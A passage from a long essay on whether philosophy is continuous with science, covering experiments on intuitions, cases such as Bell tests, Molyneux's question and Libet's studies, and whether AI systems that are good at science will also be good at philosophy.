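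Other research offers the defence some support. Researchers often use questions whose obvious answer is wrong to measure how carefully people think. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. According to Knobe, people who do well on such questions are more likely to agree with philosophers about Gettier cases. But careful thought does not always lead people towards the experts' answer. People who do well are also more likely to think that free will is incompatible with determinism, whereas about 59 per cent of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey favoured the view that the two are compatible.

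### Do philosophers rely on intuitions at all?

All these experiments seem to assume that philosophers treat the mere fact that something seems right as evidence. Herman Cappelen (2012) and Max Deutsch (2015) reject this assumption and say that philosophers instead argue for their claims about cases. Gettier, for example, argued that Smith lacks knowledge by pointing out that the coins Smith counted are not the ones that make his belief true. If this is a good argument, it doesn't matter how many students disagree with the conclusion.

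Kripke also gave reasons, including a real example. The only thing many people believe about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms for arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind discovered them earlier. If descriptivism were true, these people would be referring to Dedekind when they say "Peano", so their claim that "Peano discovered the axioms" would be true. But we think they are making a mistake about Peano. This example shows how people actually use a name, so it is better evidence than a verdict about an imaginary theft.

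Cappelen and Deutsch are right that many philosophers give reasons for their verdicts, and that surveys usually leave those reasons out. But the reasons need support too. For example, a philosopher might say it matters that Smith based his belief on Jones's coins because Smith was relying on a falsehood, that Jones would get the job, and we can't gain knowledge by inference from a falsehood. But in an example adapted from Ted Warfield, a speaker with 100 handouts counts 53 people in the room and concludes that she has enough, when there are actually 52 people. Surely she still knows that she has enough handouts, so the principle is false.

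We rejected the principle because of a judgment about a case, and it is hard to see how else we could have tested it. So philosophers who argue for their verdicts will usually depend on such judgments at some point, whether or not we call them intuitions. But a philosopher who checks her judgments against general principles, and the principles against other cases, is less likely to be misled by a single unreliable judgment. This makes Machery's conclusion less threatening, provided that her judgments about the cases don't all have the same fault.

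### What the experiments mean for continuity

If philosophers use judgments about cases as evidence, they have good reason to use psychological research on how people make them. That supports the second grade of naturalism, use. It doesn't establish continuity, because a task need not be empirical just because we can study empirically how reliably people do it. A psychologist could measure how often mathematicians overlook errors in proofs, and mathematicians ought to take an interest in the results, but the results wouldn't show that the theorems are empirical claims.

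The agreement over Gettier cases is also compatible with different views of where intuitions come from. An exceptionalist can attribute it to a shared concept of knowledge that people everywhere can apply a priori, while Kornblith can attribute it to similar experiences with those who know things and those who guess. Machery and colleagues suggest that the intuition may reflect an innate "core folk epistemology". Studies of how young children come to distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses might help decide between learning and innateness. They would not settle whether the intuition counts as a priori, because that also depends on what it takes for a belief to be justified.

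Some experimental philosophers hope to make progress on philosophical questions by finding out what causes our intuitions. Suppose researchers discovered that people hold Bill responsible only because his crime makes them angry. We might then discount that intuition and conclude that nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible. But this assumes that anger distorts our judgments of responsibility. Some philosophers would deny that, because they think holding a person responsible partly consists in responding to him with emotions like anger. So even if we knew what causes the intuition, we would still need an argument about responsibility to decide whether that cause makes the intuition untrustworthy.

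Naturalists can therefore disagree about how much these experiments matter. Kornblith thinks that philosophers should study knowledge, not our concept of it, and a survey about Bob and Jill provides evidence mainly about the concept. He could accept every result about Gettier cases and still study the behaviour of plovers to learn what knowledge is. Papineau's causal argument for physicalism also doesn't rely on intuitions about unusual cases.

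## How far empirical discoveries have settled philosophical questions

Besides testing philosophical judgments, researchers have studied the things those judgments are about, such as space, time and the will. Tsou includes in the continuity thesis the claim that empirical methods should be able to make progress on any genuine philosophical problem. We can check how much progress they have made in five well-known cases. In each, people needed a further premise to get from the data to a philosophical conclusion.

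### Kant and the shape of space

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant asked how geometers can know so much about space without measuring it. They know, for instance, that the angles of any triangle add up to 180 degrees. Kant thought this isn't true by meaning alone, because the concept of a figure with three straight sides doesn't include the sum of its angles. But nobody learned it by measuring triangles either, so geometry was one of his main examples of synthetic a priori knowledge. He explained this knowledge by arguing that our minds supply the spatial order in which we perceive things, which means that everything we perceive must follow Euclid's rules.

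Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published geometries in which a triangle's angles add up to less than 180 degrees. On a sphere they add up to more. A triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around the globe from each other, has three right angles. These results raised the question of which geometry describes the space we live in, but they didn't refute Kant, who had never said that Euclid's geometry was the only one free of contradiction.

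Einstein offered an answer in 1915 with his general theory of relativity, which implies that the Sun's mass curves the space around it and that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Without the curvature, the light would bend only half as much. Astronomers who photographed stars during the 1919 eclipse obtained values closer to the full figure, and radio astronomers have since confirmed it very precisely.

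To conclude that space is curved, we also have to assume that light takes the straightest path available. Henri Poincaré had already pointed out that we could keep Euclid's geometry by supposing that some force bends light and distorts all our measuring rods in the same way. Physicists don't believe in such a force because it would complicate their theory and have no other detectable effect. Quine described this kind of choice, and simplicity seems a good enough reason to reject the force.

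Hardly anyone still claims to know a priori that physical space is Euclidean, but some of Kant's view may survive. Perhaps we can only picture space as Euclidean, or perhaps physicists need some principles about space and time before they can measure anything. Hans Reichenbach defended the second idea in 1920, but he allowed that these principles change when physicists change their theories, which makes his claim much weaker than Kant's.

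### Is only the present real?

*Presentism* is the view that only present things exist. Presentists hold that dinosaurs did exist and our great-grandchildren may exist, but that neither are part of reality now. The view seems to require a single present across the whole universe, which is hard to reconcile with Einstein's special theory of relativity. According to that theory, observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are happening now.

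The disagreement is tiny on Earth but grows with distance. Suppose you walk at speed *v* towards a place at distance *d*. Compared with someone standing next to you, you will count as present there events that are later by about

*vd*/*c*²,

where *c* is the speed of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics* (2001) gives an example from Roger Penrose. Alice and Bob pass each other in the street, both walking at 4 kilometres an hour. Alice is walking towards the Andromeda galaxy, about two million light years away, and Bob is walking away from it. The formula gives nearly three days for each of them, in opposite directions. What is happening in Andromeda now, according to Alice, won't happen for almost six days according to Bob.

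Putnam (1967), in *Time and Physical Geometry*, used this feature of relativity to argue that the future is already real. Applied to Alice and Bob, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whatever is present for Bob is real.
2. Alice is present for Bob when they pass, so she is real.
3. No observer is privileged, so whatever is present for Alice is real too.
4. Some event in Andromeda is present for Alice but in the future for Bob.
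5. Therefore, something in Bob's future is already real.

With enough observers, we can extend this to every event, past or future. Putnam concluded that the problem "is solved by physics and not by philosophy" and doubted that any philosophical problems about time remained.

Physics supports the fourth step, but the third goes beyond what physics has shown. Physicists have found that they cannot detect a privileged observer, but that doesn't quite establish that there is none. Arthur Prior suggested that some distant events really are happening now and that we can't find out which. No experiment conflicts with this view, although an undetectable present looks a lot like Poincaré's undetectable force.

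Howard Stein instead gave up the idea that the present stretches across space. On his definition, an event has "already become" for you here and now only if a signal from it could have reached you without travelling faster than light. Alice and Bob agree about which events these are, and none of them is in the future. But the definition also means that no other event shares the present with their meeting. Craig Callender objects that anything worth calling the present should contain at least two events. Czerniawski (2020), in *Time and Physical Geometry*, complains that Stein made Putnam's proof look weaker than it is by treating reality as a relation between events instead of a property they simply have.

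Ben-Yami, in *Causal Order, Temporal Order, and Becoming in Special Relativity*, considers the idea that simultaneity at a distance is partly a convention. We can time a light signal's round trip to a distant mirror, but we have to decide how much of that time to assign to each leg. If simultaneity is partly a convention, it is partly up to us which events in Andromeda count as present for Alice, and Putnam's argument fails.

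Putnam himself changed his mind, and by 2008 he thought that whether the past and future are real is a "pseudo-question". *Putnam on Time and Special Relativity* (Dorato 2008) reports that Putnam's student Yuval Dolev decisively influenced him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why someone might think so. "Dinosaurs exist" is false if "exist" is in the present tense and true if it means "existed, exist or will exist", and neither side denies this. Relativity has made it much harder to believe in a universal present, but philosophers still disagree about whether to accept an undetectable one, and about what the dispute is.

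### Bell's theorem

One of Papineau's examples comes from Einstein's idea that particles have definite properties that quantum mechanics leaves out. The idea once seemed impossible to test, and in 1954 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli compared worrying about such things to asking how many angels can sit on the point of a needle. Ten years later, Bell derived an inequality that made it possible to test versions of the idea in which no influence travels faster than light.

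The best-known test is due to Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt (CHSH). Two particles from a common source go to distant stations, A and B. At each station a device chooses at random between two measurements, 0 and 1, and each measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose that each particle already carries an answer to both measurements, *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> for one particle and *b*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub> for the other, and that the choice made at one station can't affect the result at the other. Now consider this sum:

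*S* = *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>0</sub>(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>) + *a*<sub>1</sub>(*b*<sub>0</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>).

Since *b*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub> are each +1 or −1, one bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2. *S* is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average cannot be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts that the average can reach 2√2, or about 2.83, for suitable pairs of particles.

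Experimenters found values above 2 from the 1970s onwards, but each experiment had a loophole. In some, a signal could have passed between the stations in time to affect the results. In others, the detectors missed many particles, and those they caught might not have been typical.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once. They used electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart at Delft and finished each measurement within the 4.27 microseconds that light takes to cross that distance. They also counted every trial in which a separate signal had indicated that the electrons were entangled. In 245 trials over 220 hours, they found *S* = 2.42 ± 0.20.

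Even if the devices could remember earlier trials, a theory of the kind Bell excluded would produce a violation this large at most 3.9 per cent of the time. That is fairly modest evidence by itself, but two other groups found violations with photons less than three months later, as the Delft team notes in *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), which describes a second run.

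So at least one of the assumptions behind the bound is false, and physicists disagree about which:

- Particles might influence one another faster than light, although nobody could use this to send a message. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics works this way.
- Measurements might not reveal answers that were there beforehand.
- A measurement might have more than one result, each in a different branch of the universe, as the many-worlds interpretation implies.
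- The choice of measurements might not be independent of the particles, because something in the distant past fixed both.

*Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018) credits the 2015 tests with closing the loopholes that experimenters can avoid. They can't entirely rule out that some earlier cause influenced both the settings and the results, since whatever they use to choose the settings also has a past. Few physicists take this possibility seriously, because it would let us explain away almost any experimental result.

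Data ruled out an option more cleanly in this case than in the other four. Anyone who accepts that the settings are independent and that measurements have single results has to give up Einstein's combination of definite properties and no influence at a distance. What they believe instead affects other questions. Bohm's theory, in its usual form, requires a fact about which distant events are simultaneous, so someone who accepts it has a reason to believe in Prior's undetectable present.

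### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux wrote to John Locke about a man blind from birth who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch. Molyneux asked whether the man, if he gained his sight, could tell which was which just by looking. Locke and Molyneux thought not, because he would still have to learn how the shapes he knew by touch looked. Leibniz thought he could, if he had time to get used to seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux’s Problem* explains that philosophers at first treated the question as a thought experiment, to be answered by reflection.

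Surgeons can now treat some people who have been blind since birth. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues reported on five such patients in India, aged 8 to 17, tested within two days of surgery. The patients felt or saw a shape like a toy building block, then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98 per cent of the time when they used only touch and 92 per cent when they used only sight. But when they had felt the shape and had to recognise it by sight, they were right 58 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Three later repeated this last test and did much better, two of them within a week.

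Five people is a very small sample, though such patients are rare because doctors in rich countries treat them in infancy. A greater worry is how well the patients could see. John Schwenkler objects that they might have matched one view of a shape with another by its corners and edges, without seeing it as a solid object. Their failure might then be due to poor sight rather than a missing link between sight and touch. He suggests using simpler shapes or letting patients see the objects move, but Cheng, in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, finds difficulties with these tests too.

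In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) tested two boys in Ethiopia who had been born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each matched touch to sight in 9 trials out of 10. Someone guessing would do at least that well only about 1 per cent of the time. But the boys had had several days to learn, so this doesn't conflict with Held's result.

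*First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (Versace, Freeland and Emmerson, 2024) reports an experiment designed to exclude learning altogether. Chicks hatched in the dark with either smooth or bumpy cubes, then saw light for the first time. Of the time they spent near either a smooth or a bumpy object, those raised with smooth cubes spent 61 per cent near the smooth one, compared with 45 per cent for those raised with bumpy cubes. These figures leave out 31 of the 103 chicks, which approached neither object. This is good evidence that a brain can connect touch and sight without having experienced them together. It doesn't show that human brains can, since chicks' senses are much more mature at hatching than ours are at birth.

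The experiments have also revealed an ambiguity. Locke asked what the man could recognise "at first sight", when he might barely be able to see. If we wait until he sees well, he will probably have learned to connect sight with touch by then, because normal sight develops partly through handling things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no test on such patients can completely rule this out. Matthen and Cohen (2024), in *Molyneux's question about perceptual knowledge*, even deny that the main issue is whether the link is innate. We know far more than Locke did about how people learn to see, but philosophers now disagree about which discovery would answer Molyneux's question.

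### The timing of decisions

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. The participants watched a spot circling a clock face and reported where it was when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a movement. It began about 550 milliseconds before the wrist moved, but participants dated the urge to only about 200 milliseconds before. Many people took this to show that we don't have free will, reasoning along these lines:

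1. The readiness potential shows that the brain has already decided to move.
2. It begins before the person is aware of deciding.
3. An action is free only if a conscious decision starts it.
4. Therefore, the action is not free.

Libet had evidence for the second premise, provided that people can accurately report when they felt an urge to move. He didn't accept the conclusion, because he thought people could still cancel the movement at the last moment.

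In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene challenged the first premise. In their model, activity in the brain's movement areas, *x*, drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Over each short interval Δ*t*,

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise.

Here *I* is a weak, steady push from knowing one is supposed to move at some point, and *kx* is a leak that pulls the activity back down.

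Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the brain activity that came before. This selects moments when the activity had just drifted up to the threshold, so the average will show a slow rise even if nothing was decided when the rise began. Similarly, if we averaged a river's level over the hours before each flood, we would see a steady rise, but the flood need not have been inevitable when the rise began.

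The researchers tested the model by sometimes playing a click that told people to move at once. The quickest responses tended to follow a similar slow drift, as the model predicts, even though people couldn't have known when the click would come.

If Schurger and his colleagues are right, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, which is much closer to the time people report. That removes the main reason for thinking Libet had shown that the brain decides before we are aware of deciding, but it doesn't show that conscious decisions cause our movements.

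Libet could not test the third premise. Many philosophers think that acting freely means acting for one's own reasons, and people have little reason to flex a wrist now rather than a second later. Anyone who accepts the causal closure of physics will also expect every movement to have earlier physical causes, whatever the electrodes record. Better analysis of the data reopened a philosophical question that the data had seemed to settle.

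### A current attempt

Neuroscientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. According to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a 2022 review listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader count in 2024 found more than 200. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the best known. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicts and what would count as failure, and neutral researchers collected the data. David Chalmers was one of the paper's many authors.

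*Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters expect to find this network towards the back of the brain. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a leading part.

The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded the brain activity of 120 participants with brain scanners, 102 with magnetic sensors, and 34 patients with electrodes inside the skull.

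The results conflicted with predictions of both theories. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but mostly not which way a face was turned. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image lasted. Activity there lasted about as long as the image, but the sustained synchronisation did not appear. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that insensitive instruments do not easily explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared.

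Ferrante and colleagues admit that supporters can keep the core of either theory and change their minds about where in the brain it applies. This is confirmation holism again, with claims about brain regions as the auxiliary assumptions. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice, and repeated failures would make such changes look less and less reasonable. But the participants in Ferrante and colleagues' experiment saw every image clearly, so it concerned what the brain does during an experience. Someone who believes that experience is more than brain activity could have accepted any of the possible results.

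### Do solved questions leave philosophy?

Empirical discoveries have helped most to settle philosophical questions when someone had derived a definite prediction from a philosophical position, as Bell did. They have helped less when people disagreed about what would make something "real" or "free", because each side could accept the findings and dispute the definition.

The questions with the clearest answers, about the shape of space and the hidden properties Einstein argued for, now belong to physics. Bertrand Russell thought this was typical. He wrote in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that once definite knowledge of a subject becomes possible, people stop calling it philosophy. Newton described his work on gravity as "natural philosophy", and psychology became a separate subject only in the late nineteenth century.

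If Russell is right, philosophy's progress is easy to underestimate. Suppose that philosophers in 1700 were discussing 100 questions, and that scientists have since answered 40 of them. Someone who looks only at what philosophers discuss today will see 60 questions without agreed answers and conclude that philosophy makes no progress. Kornblith's contrast between the records of science and philosophy is open to this objection, since his examples of philosophical disputes have stayed in philosophy. However, he mainly wants to know whether to trust the theories that philosophers hold now, and for that purpose the record on the remaining questions is what matters.

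The argument also credits philosophers too easily. They asked about the shape of space, but mathematicians and physicists did most of the work to answer the question. To measure progress fairly, we would have to list the questions philosophers were asking at some date and follow each one, whichever discipline it ended up in. The five cases here are not a fair sample of those questions, because they became famous through experiments that seemed relevant to them. Nobody has found an experiment that bears in the same way on whether numbers exist or what justice requires.

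An exceptionalist can say that the questions that left philosophy were empirical all along and that the ones that remain are truly philosophical, but it is hard to judge in advance which questions are empirical. Kant was sure that no measurement could bear on whether space is Euclidean, and Pauli thought it pointless to ask about properties nobody had measured. Both were mistaken, so if nobody can yet think of a way to test a question, that is only weak evidence that science cannot answer it.

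## What continuity predicts about AI systems that are good at science

If philosophers and scientists use the same methods, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that becomes good at science should become good at philosophy too. Quine had no reason to consider this, but AI systems have since begun to produce new mathematical results. *AI for Philosophy* (Strohmaier, 2026) mentions one system that disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry and another that found a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. According to Laas, in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest* ("On the automation of philosophy"), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 by a new model that had reportedly solved many open problems in mathematics.

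We can write out the inference from continuity like this:

1. Philosophers use the methods of science.
2. AI systems are good at science because they have mastered those methods.
3. A system that has mastered them on narrow questions can also apply them to more general ones.
4. Therefore, AI systems that are good at science will become good at philosophy.

The online post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* comes close to stating this argument. It starts from Williamson's view that philosophy is one more science, and infers that a system that can use the methods of science should also be able to use those of philosophy. It adds that if philosophers make progress in small steps and don't depend on rare geniuses, many copies of a system could work on parts of a problem at once.

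Naturalism supplies only the first premise. The other two are about what AI systems have learned and how far it generalizes, so someone could accept everything Quine wrote about philosophy and still reject both.

### Answers that a computer can check

The matrix result shows why the second premise is doubtful. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method from 1969 needs 49, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works even for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve generated many candidate programs, scored each one automatically, and built new candidates from the best. Developers also train language models on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce whatever led to correct answers.

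If AI systems owe their strength to this kind of checking, the second premise gives the wrong explanation for it. We should then expect them to do well where someone can check the answers, but we would have no particular reason to expect the same in philosophy. However, such training might also teach a general method. A student who practises on exercises with answers at the back of the book may learn how to reason or only how to do that kind of exercise, and we can't tell which from her marks on similar exercises.

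Quine's holism makes the third premise harder to defend. Anyone who trained an AI system on failed predictions would face the astronomers' problem with Mercury, since a failure doesn't show which assumption to correct. Experience also bears least directly on the most general claims. So if philosophy is the most general part of science, a holist should expect AI systems to get less useful feedback there than almost anywhere else. (This is an inference from Quine's view, which was about human knowledge.)

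Philosophy may be easier for AI than science in one respect, because philosophers seldom need new data, while astronomers often have to wait for a new telescope before they can make progress. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and thinks philosophy is mostly a priori, therefore expects AI systems to make faster progress in philosophy than in narrowly empirical fields (*Can AI do philosophy?*). But with fewer observations, these systems would also have fewer chances to catch mistakes, so they could produce wrong answers faster instead of making progress.

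### Wei Dai's exceptionalism

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who works on cryptography and AI safety, doubts that the same AI methods will work for both science and philosophy. In an interview with Forethought, a research organization, he discussed whether AI systems' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. In 2023 he wrote that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two use methods that look different, at least on the surface. An online exchange in 2025 contrasted this view with Williamson's.

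In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy with the simpler problem of getting image generators to draw hands properly. He points out that anyone can recognize a badly drawn hand, that the anatomy is not mysterious, and that developers can always take more photographs of hands. In philosophy, good training data is scarce, and a lot of unhelpful writing is also called philosophy. A bad argument about free will is also much harder to recognize than a badly drawn hand.

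In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as extremely slow and thinks people have therefore used it mainly to find faster ways of solving whole classes of problems. They worked on the philosophy of science instead of individual scientific problems, and on logic instead of individual mathematical problems. If he is right, an AI system could master all the faster methods without learning to do the philosophy that produced them.

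Dai also observes that many cryptographers are highly intelligent, careful thinkers but not good philosophers, which he finds hard to explain if the methods are the same. This is weaker evidence, because most physicists would also make poor historians without further training, and many cryptographers may just not be interested in philosophy.

His most specific challenge is to find a philosophical counterpart to Solomonoff induction, an idealized rule for predicting future observations. The rule combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. Each extra binary digit halves a program's weight.

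For instance, if two programs fit the data equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight. Dai admits that the rule is far from a perfect account of science, and no computer could carry it out. But he thinks philosophy has nothing even remotely like it. *Towards the operationalization of philosophy and wisdom* offers a tentative formalization of philosophy, which could be a start on what he wants.

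*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* says that Williamson usually takes each alleged difference between philosophy and other sciences and argues that it misdescribes one of them or doesn't matter. An anti-exceptionalist could extend this strategy to Dai's challenge. Geologists have no formal rule of their own either. If Solomonoff induction describes how evidence supports any theory, it covers geology, and if the continuity thesis is true, it covers philosophy as well. Newton also managed without such a rule, and today's AI systems don't follow Solomonoff induction.

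This is a fair answer to the demand for a separate formal rule, but Solomonoff induction handles philosophical questions poorly. People who believe in chairs and people who believe only in particles expect the same observations, so the rule could favour one view only because its program is shorter, and which program is shorter can depend on the programming language. The rule also does not determine which actions are wrong.

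If philosophy is just another science, Dai can still ask why we understand it so much less well than the rest of science. One answer from the exchange, much like Russell's, is that questions leave philosophy once people know how to study them, so the ones that remain are hard almost by definition. That seems right, but it supports Dai's view more than Williamson's, because it means AI systems could find philosophy unusually difficult even if it doesn't differ in kind from science. The post sets out Williamson's view but concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

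### Choosing a method by its record

Carl Shulman has proposed a way to deliberately rely on something like the third premise. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, we would build several superintelligent systems that form beliefs in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. We would find out which does best on questions we can check in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust its answers to questions we can't check.

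Kornblith also trusts methods with a good record, so this plan should appeal to naturalists. But the test might not distinguish between systems that reason differently about morality. Suppose one system trusts moral intuitions about particular cases and another trusts simple moral principles. They could be equally good at forecasting the weather and still disagree about pushing someone in front of a trolley. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan could fail because reaching the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

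He also suggests that philosophers could grade AI systems on their reasoning, and that the best systems could then grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on good philosophy being easier to recognize than to produce. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubts that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith distinguishes whether AI systems will be capable of the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection from whether they will be disposed to do it. (He works at the AI company Anthropic but was not writing on its behalf.) He thinks the capability will probably come by default eventually, because systems that are better than humans at everything will be better at philosophy too.

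That is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't tell us much about a system that is better than humans only at science. Carlsmith's more useful reason, given in a footnote, is close to the continuity thesis. He suggests that much of philosophy plausibly extends clear conceptual reasoning, together with logic, consistency with empirical findings and a preference for simple theories.

However, he makes an exception for philosophy that depends on how humans think. Philosophers often have to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases, and he doubts that there is always one correct way to do it. One of his examples is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their present moral practices to this case in different ways, and they may care which way an AI system chooses even if no way is objectively right. Teaching a system this part of philosophy may then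 be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it physics, where all rational beings might reach similar practices.

Carlsmith expects the same of some questions outside ethics. There may be no true answer, for instance, about whether one of our concepts still applies after a major change in scientific theory. Stich had a similar doubt about whether to say that beliefs don't exist. If both are right, a system could know all of neuroscience and there would be no further fact to settle the question.

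The third premise would then fail for part of philosophy, but this needn't make the capability hard to acquire. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many examples of how people extend their concepts. Carlsmith therefore worries more about disposition than capability. A system might know how people would distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion and still not apply the distinction as they would. Asking them wouldn't always help, because the way the system phrased the question might determine their answer.

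He also thinks philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other work that we can't test straight away. We can compare a forecast with what happens later, or at least grade older forecasts made by the same method. In ethics we can observe that people have come to agree, but that doesn't settle whether they are right.

### The case for AI-driven philosophy

Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research because philosophical questions depend on one another. Work in metaphysics, for example, may need results from semantics, epistemology or physics. AI systems can search all these debates at once, restate published theories in formal terms and look for counterexamples. He thinks existing technology is good enough, although he knows of no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.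 The connections between questions make philosophical claims hard to test, but they also give AI systems more material to search, so holism seems to count both for and against the inference from skill at science to skill at philosophy.

A simple case shows what such a search could find. Greco defends the thesis that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Suppose that Anna is looking at a 10-metre tree, that all trees are a whole number of metres tall, and that she can't distinguish heights that differ by only a metre. For all she can tell, the tree is 9, 10 or 11 metres tall, so she knows that it is under 12. But if it were 11 metres tall, it could be 12 for all she could tell, and she wouldn't know that it is under 12. Since she can't rule out that it is 11, she doesn't know that she knows it is under 12.

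A computer could easily find this counterexample by trying out small models. But that search couldn't show that the model correctly describes what people know, and a defender of the thesis will deny that it does. Strohmaier accepts that areas where answers can be checked, such as decision theory and formal epistemology, are among the most promising. Elsewhere he expects AI systems to help show which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium". That would be useful, but several incompatible positions might reach one.

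Louis Vervoort relies on continuity more directly. In *Problem Solving in Philosophy* (2026), he proposes essentially the method of theoretical physics and claims that philosophy can now be about as certain as natural science. Laas explains that the method is first to map the existing solutions to a problem, then to look for a consistent theory that solves as many related problems as possible. A theory of causation, for example, should fit both science and our belief that people are responsible for what they freely do. Vervoort thinks language models already do the mapping very well and will do more and more of the theory-building.

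*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) reports that chatbots correctly identified causes in cases that philosophers dispute. The cases are diagrams of cells that make one another fire or prevent one another from firing. To check the answers, however, Vervoort and Nikolaev had to take a position on the question in dispute, which they did by proposing their own definition of a cause. The result therefore won't persuade anyone who rejects that definition.

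### How the predictions compare

Other views of philosophy lead to different predictions, which the table gives in rough form. Most are inferences, since few supporters of these views have discussed AI.

| View of philosophy | What would make an AI system good at it | What success in science would show |
|---|---|---|
| It is continuous with science | General skill at weighing evidence and theories | A good sign, if the skill survives weaker feedback |
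| It depends on a priori insight | Reliable intuitions | Little, though success in mathematics might be a better sign |
| It includes reasons and norms that no science describes (liberal naturalism) | Scientific knowledge, plus an ability to recognize good reasons | A good sign for some questions only |
| It clarifies concepts | Skill with language | Very little |
| It resembles literature | A distinctive voice and outlook | Almost nothing |

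The view that philosophy clarifies concepts may lead to the most optimistic prediction. A participant in the 2025 exchange argued that if Wittgenstein was right, language models may soon match the best human philosophers. People already use these models to clarify and criticize writing, and developers have a commercial reason to keep improving them at this. But clarifying a paragraph is easier than finding the misleading comparison behind Augustine's puzzle about time. Wittgenstein also thought that ordinary language leads us into such confusions, so a system that learned from human writing might reproduce them.

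The philosopher Daniel Kaufman holds the literary view. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), he says that philosophers will never converge on a "pile of truths", and that it matters whose experience and outlook a work expresses. Laas gives the example of Epicurus, who said that pleasure is the point of life. Epicurus was a mortal creature like us who had tried living that way, which gives us some reason to hope his advice will work, whereas ChatGPT has not lived at all. This is a good reason to prefer Epicurus on how to live, but not on whether a definition of knowledge has a counterexample. In the comments on Kaufman's piece, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero replied that even if philosophers never agree, they learn which arguments fail and why, and that AI systems should excel at mapping this.

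Success by AI systems at philosophy wouldn't by itself confirm continuity, because several views allow for it. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, expects AI systems to be good at philosophy while treating it as mostly a priori. Failure wouldn't refute continuity either, because poor feedback could explain it. A more informative test would compare how AI systems do on philosophy and on scientific questions that are about as hard to check, such as how human language began. If they did equally badly on both, the lack of feedback would be the likely cause. If they did well on the origin of language but badly on philosophy, exceptionalists would have better evidence that philosophy requires something different.

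## How well AI systems do philosophy so far

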